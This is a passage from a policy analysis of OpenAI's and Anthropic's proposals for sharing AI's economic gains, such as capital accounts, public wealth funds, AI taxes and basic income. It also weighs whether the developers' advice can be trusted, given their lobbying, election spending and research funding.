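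Anthropic admits that the accounts would not cushion job losses that happen soon. It puts them in its first tier because they need time to grow. At a return of 5 per cent a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $1,158 after three years and $2,407 after 18. Someone who lost a job paying $40,000 a year three years after the account opened would have about a week and a half's pay in it.

After 18 years of growth, a $1,000 deposit would be worth only about three weeks' pay for someone earning $40,000 a year. The government would have to deposit about $16,600 at the start for the account to reach a full year's pay in that time. Doing this for the 3.6 million or so children born in the United States each year would cost about $60 billion a year, compared with $3.6 billion for $1,000 deposits. A single $1,000 deposit for each of roughly 200 million working-age adults would cost $200 billion.

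Britain tried something similar with its Child Trust Fund, which gave most children born between September 2002 and January 2011 at least £250 to invest. A new government stopped it to save money. Money in a person's own name is harder for a government to take back than a benefit, but the owner has to know it exists to claim it. In 2025 the tax authority said more than 750,000 young adults had not claimed their accounts, worth about £2,200 each on average.

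Anthropic also wants to let equity in AI companies fund the accounts. It notes that they can currently hold only index funds, which track a broad market. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, proposes accounts for adults that would hold technology stocks.

The case for AI shares is that they act as a kind of insurance. If AI replaces accountants and its makers grow rich, an accountant who owns part of those makers gets something back. The insurance fails if competition keeps AI cheap, because the gains then go to the banks and shops that use AI, or to their customers. An index fund covers more of those possibilities. The effect also depends heavily on how the shares get into the account. A donation by the company moves wealth from its owners to the public, whereas if the account buys shares at the market price, the existing owners receive full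 value and the public takes on the risk.

### OpenAI's public wealth fund

A public wealth fund is a pool of investments that the public owns, with the returns going to citizens or the state. Fortune (2026) calls it the most radical proposal in OpenAI's April paper on industrial policy. In the passage Gardels quotes, the fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. It would hold a mix of long-term assets in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left the hardest question, how to finance the fund, for policymakers and AI companies to work out together.

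Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required that at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, mostly from oil, go into such a fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund invests the money around the world, and since 1982 it has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children. The 2025 dividend was $1,000. The payments are popular, but politicians can still cut them. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, the governor roughly halved the dividend to help balance the budget.

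One weakness in the comparison is that Alaska owned its oil from the start and charged companies to extract it, while investors own OpenAI. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that technology companies differ greatly from the industries behind the Alaskan and Norwegian funds. One reply is that language models learned from text that millions of people wrote without payment, so the public supplied part of the raw material. This is a fair argument for paying the public something, but it doesn't establish how much, whereas a state that owns an oilfield can use the price of oil as a guide.

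In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) expected power to shift from labour to capital and proposed taxing companies and land as a source of funding. According to Gardels, the plan would have companies above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value each year. If the public kept every share, it would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years and more than half after 28.

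### The talks over a public stake

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that the public take 50 per cent of AI companies such as OpenAI and put the shares in a wealth fund. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman asked to meet Sanders that week and told him that he too wanted the public to own equity in AI companies. Altman could not support 50 per cent but offered to work with Sanders on the general idea.

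President Trump took up the idea on 5 June. He told reporters that "it almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and that AI executives would probably visit the White House the following week to discuss it. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him calling such a partnership "a beautiful thing".

Trump had precedent for a public stake in OpenAI, since the government had already acquired a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. But it got those shares in return for subsidies Intel was due to receive, and there was no similar bargain to strike with OpenAI. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans equity in AI companies.

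In early July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks on public ownership of a stake in OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the stake at 1 to 5 per cent and reported that the company had been discussing the plan with White House officials for more than a year. OpenAI would donate the shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reported that Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5 per cent too. Days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed such a stake.

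By October Sanders had turned the 50 per cent plan into a bill that would create a $7 trillion fund. That month Cameron still described the wealth fund as an idea in circulation, while OpenAI and Anthropic were getting closer to selling shares on the stock market. Going public would make a donation harder, because OpenAI would have to persuade its new shareholders, probably including pension funds, to give up part of what they had just bought.

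The size of the stake determines whether the payments would be large enough for anyone to notice. Suppose the fund pays out 4 per cent of its value each year, divided equally among 340 million Americans.

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $5 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's plan | $700 billion | $82 |
| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | $824 |

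On its own, OpenAI's offer would pay each American about the price of a sandwich each year. Its value lies in possible future growth. If the companies became ten times as valuable, a 5 per cent stake in all of them would pay as much as Sanders's proposed 50 per cent stake would pay now.

Critics worry more about what ownership would do to the government. Kimball (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that Sanders's plan would give Washington major control over the companies and a reason to make sure they never fail. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, gave the plan that name and warned against nationalisation. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation, among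 other things.

Even a small government stake in an AI company creates a serious conflict of interest. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two of its models. If the government had owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, that order would have helped OpenAI against a rival. Altman's suggestion that every leading company give the government the same share would remove the reason to favour one of them, but the government would still profit from regulating the whole industry lightly.

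Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends". An independent fund could also reduce the danger by holding shares without votes and investing most of its money elsewhere, as OpenAI's original proposal for a mix of assets would allow. Norway separates ownership from regulation more completely because its oil fund invests only abroad, but the United States cannot do the same if the aim is to own American AI companies.

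### Taxes on capital, consumption, computing and automated labour

A government can claim part of AI's gains without owning anything. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that a tax is the best way to secure the public's position as "a co-owner of AI". Tax authorities already exist, and a tax does not depend on a company's willingness to donate. However, the simplest taxes on profits bring in little money from companies that make no profit, which is a concern for firms that Zuckerman describes as struggling to become profitable.

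OpenAI's April paper recommended higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that the paper also recommended taxes on automated labour. OpenAI's language was milder by June, when it listed "tax modernization" among the possible measures in its economic agenda and gave no rates (OpenAI, 2026).

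General taxes on capital reach the gains wherever they end up. If a bank replaces its call centre with an assistant and competition keeps the assistant cheap, the bank makes the extra profit, and a tax on AI companies would miss it. The usual objection is that investors will invest less or move their money abroad. Capital gains taxes have another weakness, which is that owners normally pay only when they sell. A founder whose shares rise by $10 billion owes nothing on that gain until then, and can live on money borrowed against the shares. Altman's levy in shares would avoid this problem by taking a portion of the company every year, whether or not anyone sold.

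A consumption tax falls on spending, whether the money came from wages, dividends or a wealth fund, so its base does not shrink when labour's share of income falls. Most countries already have one, usually called value added tax, but the United States has no national version. The tax takes a larger share of income from poorer households because they spend more of what they earn, and the standard remedy is a rebate. With a 10 per cent tax and a $2,000 rebate for everyone, a person who spends $20,000 a year breaks even, while one who spends $100,000 pays $8,000 more than they get back.

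Anthropic also mentions taxes on AI use, based on tokens, computing power or revenue. A token tax would be easy to collect because developers already count tokens to bill their customers, but token use would be a poor measure of harm. A clinic that has a model check every diagnosis could pay as much as a company that uses one to replace its staff. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026) says that teams of agents may use more tokens because they plan, criticise and retry, and still be more efficient. A token tax would discourage this checking. It could also push customers towards running downloaded models abroad.

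Taxes on automated labour target displacement directly, but it is hard to prove which jobs AI replaced. A government can avoid this problem by ending tax breaks that favour machines. South Korea took a step in this direction in 2017, when it decided to reduce a tax deduction for investment in automation. Bringing the tax on software closer to the tax on wages seems the best place to start, because it would correct an existing distortion and make sense even if AI displaced few people. Justifying heavier taxes on AI alone would require stronger evidence than anyone has yet produced.

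### Universal basic income

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, regardless of their income or whether they are looking for work. It would reach people whom unemployment insurance does not cover, and officials would not have to decide why anyone was out of work.

The main objection to a guaranteed income has always been that people would stop working. The largest recent American trial found a small effect on work. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Those who received the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*). Sam Altman helped to fund the study.

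A German trial that reported in 2025 gave 107 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone €1,200 a month for three years. They kept working about 40 hours a week, as did the comparison group. With so few recipients, the trial could have missed a modest change in how much they worked.

Alaska's dividend provides evidence on payments to a whole population. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it had no effect on total employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that residents spend the money locally, which creates jobs and offsets any drop in the number of people who want to work. But the dividend is much smaller than a basic income that someone could live on.

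These results ease the worry that people would stop working, which matters less anyway in an economy with too few jobs. They provide little evidence on how to pay for the scheme, because donors financed the American and German trials and oil financed Alaska's dividend. Paying $1,000 a month to about 267 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of national income. In the earlier example with a labour share of 50 per cent, raising that amount by taxing only capital would increase the capital tax rate from 18 to about 38 per cent. The net burden would be lower because many recipients would also pay extra tax, but it would still be by far the largest of any measure in this area.

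No trial has reproduced the conditions in which Anthropic would consider a basic income. Participants in past trials could find jobs if they wanted them, and most people around them worked. People in a town where a third of adults have no prospect of work might respond very differently. Anthropic has set aside $200 million for trials and evaluations of economic policies. It would learn more by using the money to pay everyone in a town that has lost a major employer than by funding another study of scattered individuals.

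### Access to AI as a way of sharing

OpenAI also proposes to share the technology itself. In Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, the company argues that everyone has a "Right to AI" and compares it to electricity and clean water. The right would cover a useful basic service, but not unmediated access to the most advanced systems. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set the goal of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and recall how electricity changed life in rural American towns.

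In the mid-1930s, only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because power companies saw no profit in running lines to the rest. Most of those farms got it after the federal government lent money to farmers' cooperatives to build their own lines. If AI is like electricity, this history supports public financing and alternatives to private suppliers, as well as wide use of a company's product.

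OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT in 180 countries and territories and that about one in six internet users worldwide does so each week. More of its users earn under $100,000 than over it. But use remains very uneven between countries. In September 2025 the Anthropic Economic Index compared each country's use of Claude with its working-age population. Singapore's use was 4.6 times the expected level, India's about a quarter of it and Nigeria's a fifth. Use also varied widely within the United States, with Utah and Washington, DC at almost four times the expected level. Because these figures cover only Claude, low use in a country such as Nigeria may simply mean that people there prefer another company's product.

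The gap in AI use between firms is growing quickly. OpenAI compared the 10% of its business customers that use AI most with those in the middle. The heavy users generated 2.6 times as much text per active user in January 2026 and 8.3 times as much by June. Employees in both groups had access to the models. OpenAI attributes the difference to training, tools, access to company information and redesigned work, and accepts that access to the models alone will not spread the economic benefits. More text does not always mean more useful work, so the gap in results may be smaller.

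Equal access would not guarantee anyone an income either. Suppose a freelance designer makes five brochures a week at $200 each, and AI allows ten. If rivals have the same tools and the price falls to $100, the designer still earns $1,000 a week. If it falls to $60, income drops to $600. Customers gain from cheaper brochures in both cases, and some may start businesses they could not have afforded before. OpenAI reports that at least 4 million Americans have used ChatGPT to run, start or plan a business, though people who plan a business may never earn a living from it.

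In *The Participation Economy*, written for G20 ministers, OpenAI asks governments to treat access to advanced AI as economic infrastructure, to provide it through libraries, schools and small-business programmes, and to offer computing credits. Much of that spending could go to OpenAI and its competitors. OpenAI also asks governments to let people move their data and agents between providers, which would make it easier for customers to leave OpenAI. A government that pays for access would be wise to insist on this portability, and to give people the money or credits to spend with any provider.

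## Whether developers' advice can be trusted

OpenAI and Anthropic advise governments on how to prepare for the effects of technology they sell, so they have a reason to recommend policies that suit them, though this does not make those policies wrong. Their record is mixed. OpenAI took three years to publish advice it had promised "soon", and its president helped fund a campaign against a politician who had written rules similar to some that OpenAI later proposed. But both companies have also suggested measures that would cost them money, and Anthropic has offered to pay for research that could support taxes on its own products.

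### The promise of March 2023

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it promised to "soon publish recommendations on steps society can take to prepare for AI's effects", along with initial ideas for projecting the economic impact. It warned that GPT-4 or later models could automate some jobs, push down wages and eventually affect work that requires years of education, such as legal services.

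OpenAI kept the part of its promise about economic projections within days, when Eloundou and colleagues published their estimates of how exposed occupations were to language models. The estimates helped economists decide which occupations to watch, but they did not include advice on how to prepare.

For the rest of 2023, OpenAI's advice was mostly about extreme risks. In May its leaders called for an international body to inspect the most powerful AI projects, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. In the autumn the company ran a contest for ideas about how people might misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, and reported that roughly 70 per cent of entrants emphasised persuasion. Madry, an OpenAI researcher, told the Senate that it was imperative to take catastrophic risk "extremely seriously". An employment ministry or an exam board would have found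 little to act on in this work, though a security agency could have used it.

OpenAI's Economic Blueprint of January 2025 covered the economy, but it mainly advised the United States on how to build more AI by attracting investment in chips, data, energy and skilled workers. *AI progress and recommendations*, a short post from November 2025, came closer to what OpenAI had promised. It accepted that the economic transition might be very difficult and called for shared safety standards, stronger defences against misuse, regular measurement of AI's effects and wide access to the technology. It did not suggest how to support anyone who lost work, so only a generous reader could say that OpenAI had kept its promise, after almost 32 months.

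The April 2026 paper on industrial policy was the first to clearly fulfil the promise, because it contained proposals on income, tax and working hours. It came out just over three years after the promise and nearly a year after OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT.

The most likely explanation for the delay is that advice on job loss was a low priority until the subject became politically urgent. The delay does not prove bad faith, since there was hardly any evidence about AI and jobs in 2023 and careful advice takes time. But OpenAI called its 2026 ideas "early and exploratory", and it could have published such ideas in 2023. Altman had already proposed taxing companies and land in a personal essay in 2021.

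### The argument from self-interest

The usual argument against trusting developers is that they earn more when people adopt AI quickly and that their advice influences the rules they will have to follow. Critics conclude that developers will recommend policies that cost them little.

Developers do have a financial interest in wide adoption. *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, by the Washington think tank Searchlight, notes that OpenAI, then worth $852 billion, has "an existential financial interest" in broad adoption. Anthropic is under similar pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, analyses the prospectus the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, which it can afford only if customers buy far more than they do now. According to Mowshowitz, the company also says it will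 lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own development, and it will not slow down alone.

However, developers also need the public to tolerate them. In November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A company that hopes to sell AI for decades therefore has a selfish reason to want governments to look after displaced workers, though it would prefer that others pay for this. It may also gain from warning about job loss, because employers who hear that AI could soon do half of their junior staff's work may hurry to buy it. Such warnings sound like admissions, but they don't prove that a developer is being honest.

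There is less evidence that developers' advice shapes the rules. In 2024 OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced models, and he did. But Google, Meta and several prominent Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, so the effect of OpenAI's lobbying is unknown. Neither company's 2026 paper appears to have led any government to enact any of its main economic proposals. The federal capital accounts that Anthropic wants to expand existed before its paper. Developers may have more influence over which ideas governments consider, because a legislator who starts from a company's list may never think about what the company left out.

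The critics' conclusion is only partly right, because some of the proposals would cost developers a great deal.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Likely effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding for access to AI | Taxpayers | More sales |
| Wage insurance and longer unemployment benefits | Taxpayers | Little direct cost |
| Regular reports on how customers use AI | Developers and employers | Some cost and less secrecy |
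| Compulsory outside evaluation of the strongest models | Developers | Higher costs and possible delays |
| Higher taxes on capital gains and AI earnings | Investors and AI companies | Lower profits after tax |
| Donated shares for the public | Existing shareholders | Loss of up to 5 per cent of the company |

Self-interest may have affected the timing and detail of the companies' proposals more than their choice of proposals. Anthropic wants wage insurance now but would consider taxes on AI use only once unemployment passed historical peaks. It calls sharing the gains "the central challenge", but the only sharing measure it wants governments to start immediately is capital accounts. OpenAI did not specify rates for its proposed taxes or how its proposed wealth fund would be financed.

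Another, innocent explanation is that expensive measures should require stronger evidence. A company could help outsiders tell the two explanations apart by stating now a specific tax rate and the conditions under which it would support that rate. Neither company has yet made a commitment that precise.

### Critics and defenders of OpenAI's paper

Two days after OpenAI published its April paper, Tech Policy Press ran the harshest of the detailed criticisms. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) calls the paper "marketing copy dressed as policy proposals". In one section, OpenAI asks policymakers to help workers start companies by using AI for the overheads, but doesn't specify what the government should do. OpenAI also recommends structured ways for the public to influence how models behave, which Salvaggio points out the company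 could introduce without waiting for a law.

Salvaggio's best evidence is the comparison with SB 1047. The bill would have required outside audits, incident reports and safety protocols, protected whistleblowers and created a public computing cluster. Less than two years after helping to defeat it, OpenAI proposed audits, incident reports and wider access to AI. Salvaggio acknowledges that the company may have objected to the details, or to a state making the rules. OpenAI said in 2024 that it preferred federal rules, and its support for the AI bill before Congress in November 2026 is consistent with that preference. But a company that wanted federal law to replace stricter state laws could take the same position.

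Salvaggio also cites OpenAI's promise to give 20 per cent of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. According to Salvaggio, the team received only 1 to 2 per cent, on ageing hardware, before the company dissolved it. This failure is more serious than the late policy advice because OpenAI had named a figure and controlled the computers needed to keep the promise.

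Salvaggio also objects that a public wealth fund would link social programmes to the AI industry's success. This is a drawback, because people whose yearly payments depended on AI profits would have a reason to vote against regulating AI companies. OpenAI's proposed mix of assets would weaken that incentive.

The experts in the Fortune article *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) are more divided. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, calls OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate but takes its paper seriously and agrees that governments are behind. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, credits OpenAI for putting the ideas on paper but says that the Senate heard them all in nine AI sessions in 2023 and 2024. Feliz thinks the ideas still lack a way to carry them out.

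If Feliz is right that the ideas are old, the charge of self-interest is weaker. Economists and officials supported better unemployment insurance and a say for workers long before OpenAI did, and anyone can judge those policies on the evidence without trusting the company. But who wrote the list still matters when considering what it leaves out. Salvaggio notes, for example, that OpenAI calls for respect for labour rights while journalists and authors are suing it.

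Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment is also sceptical, arguing that changes on this scale need years of political work and that proposing them without doing that work amounts to "cover for regulatory nihilism". Leicht would rather the industry put its lobbying skills and political money behind them.

More favourable readers are also wary. Gardels, writing in Noema, suspects that any technology company's proposals will primarily serve its own interests, but considers OpenAI's more visionary and comprehensive than anything from policymakers. Gardels also praises Anthropic for resisting the Pentagon over the use of the company's models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute is better evidence of Anthropic's principles than any policy paper, because the company risked losing a powerful customer.

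Searchlight finds "a solid foundation of redistributive ideas" in the paper and wants Congress to hold OpenAI to them. For example, OpenAI has supported the idea that AI companies should help pay to modernise the electricity grid, so it would look inconsistent if it opposed a bill requiring this. Searchlight objects to OpenAI's idea of extra help for particular industries because earlier programmes like this excluded too many workers.

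Both of these readers liked ideas they already supported. Searchlight had published its own plan for a grid fund, and Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which has long promoted wider ownership of capital. Their approval is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, but it shows that people with no stake in the company can find the proposals worthwhile.

### Lobbying

Both companies have sharply increased their spending on federal lobbying. Fortune (2026) gives figures for the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, and Quartz (2026) for the second quarter of 2026.

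| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $560,000 | $360,000 |
| January to March 2026 | $1.02 million | $1.56 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.2 million | $1.97 million |

Lobbying spending continued to grow from July to September, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by POGO, a group that monitors government. OpenAI and Anthropic still spend much less on lobbying than the largest technology companies. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the first half of the year (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Washington's lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's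 *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

These totals show how much effort the companies put into lobbying, but not what they asked for. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) names export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects of Anthropic's lobbying. Its list, which is incomplete, does not include support for displaced workers. Either company could respond to Leicht's criticism by publishing how much of its lobbying budget goes to the economic measures it recommends.

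### Election spending

The industry's election spending is easier to compare with its advice. Most of it goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections.

Leading the Future, one of two rival networks, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

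Their most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

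The RAISE Act requires developers to report serious incidents, a policy OpenAI had endorsed in its April paper. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Goldman that OpenAI's ideas on audits and incident reports were good, but he hoped the company would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". Brockman's donations are personal, and a company's president may hold different views from its policy staff. But OpenAI cannot expect critics to ignore the donations, particularly since Goldman reports that the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, is also considered a force behind the network.

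Anthropic's political spending matches its published advice better. It has given $40 million to Public First Action, a related non-profit, on condition that the group spends none of it on elections. The gift may still free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic could also benefit from rules that smaller rivals find harder to afford, although its own proposals would exempt most small companies.

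POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who says "all of the money" is on the side of no regulation. The Bores race contradicts this, since the side that wanted more regulation spent nearly twice as much and still lost.

The adverts gave voters little idea of what the donors wanted. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports an analysis of more than 300 online video campaigns by the investigative group Bellingcat. One advert praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Neither slogan is about AI, and a company that wanted an open debate about AI policy would not campaign this way.

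The spending had less effect than either side hoped. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, and only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending by late October had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Paying for research

On 9 June OpenAI was still reviewing possible recipients of the research grants and credits it had offered with its April paper. The paper received more than 400 responses, which shows that people were interested but not that OpenAI changed any of its views. The credits cost OpenAI less than their face value and encourage researchers to use its products.

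Anthropic started its research funding in 2025 by offering economists grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for studies they could finish within six months. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) describes a $200 million fund for trials and pilots around the world. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund could support roughly 7 to 40 projects.

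The agenda includes questions whose answers could hurt Anthropic, and the company would probably have chosen safer subjects if it wanted only flattering results. For example, researchers could compare taxes on corporate profits, capital gains, computing and automation, or test whether workplaces do better when workers help design the AI systems they use. The agenda also suggests a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand job-support programmes to see whether they could cope with a sudden wave of unemployment.

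Independence is still a concern. Anthropic chooses the projects, and economists who hope for another $10 million grant may hesitate to criticise it. Because the fund will not make grants below $1 million or accept applications from individuals, the money will go mainly to large institutions. The sum is also small for Anthropic, at about 0.15 per cent of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company has on hand. An independent panel could choose the projects at no extra cost, and governments could use the results with more confidence.

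### What independent access to data would settle

Developers can reasonably reply that only they can see what tasks people use their models for and how quickly this changes. Anthropic has published datasets on use since 2025, and its *Economic Research* lists a fifth report on how people use Claude, covering February 2026. OpenAI published a study of about 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations in September 2025.

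Research that AI developers conduct or contribute to has not always supported their public positions. Massenkoff and McCrory's findings for Anthropic were much less alarming than its chief executive's warnings about job losses, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used OpenAI's exposure scores to reach their worrying results on young workers.

Developers decide what to measure and what to publish. Suppose a company studied 40 occupations and reported on the ten in which its customers gained most. Every figure could be accurate, and the report could still badly mislead readers. Medicine has a similar problem, because drug companies run most of the trials of their own drugs. Regulators use those trials, but they demand the data and check it.

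Independent access to developers' records would be most useful for explaining why studies that compare occupations and studies that compare employers reach different conclusions about AI's effect on jobs. One difficulty is that researchers usually have to ask workers or firms how much they use AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have records of which businesses bought access, when they started and how much they used it.

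If researchers could match those records with official payroll data, they could see where hiring fell first. A fall that began at the firms using AI most and spread to their competitors would point to AI, but if hiring fell at all kinds of firms at once, that would suggest a wider cause, such as weak demand. The researchers would need records from several developers, because many firms use more than one model, and they would still miss firms that run downloaded models on their own computers.

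Access could also help settle whether chatbots make some users' distress worse, but it could not settle how heavily to tax AI companies or how much to pay people who lose work, because those two questions depend on values as well as facts.

Companies already disclose risks in detail when the law requires it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's prospectus contains little about risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus for the public. The imbalance is unsurprising because a prospectus is meant to inform investors, who can sue if a company misleads them. A public version would need similar penalties for misleading readers to be useful.

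Developers may object that their customers' use is confidential. The US Census Bureau already lets approved researchers analyse confidential tax and business records in secure facilities, where officials check the results before they leave. To study hiring, researchers would need each firm's monthly use and the broad types of task, but not the text of anyone's conversations. Anthropic has already asked governments to require AI companies to report how people use their models, so it would find it hard to refuse such access.
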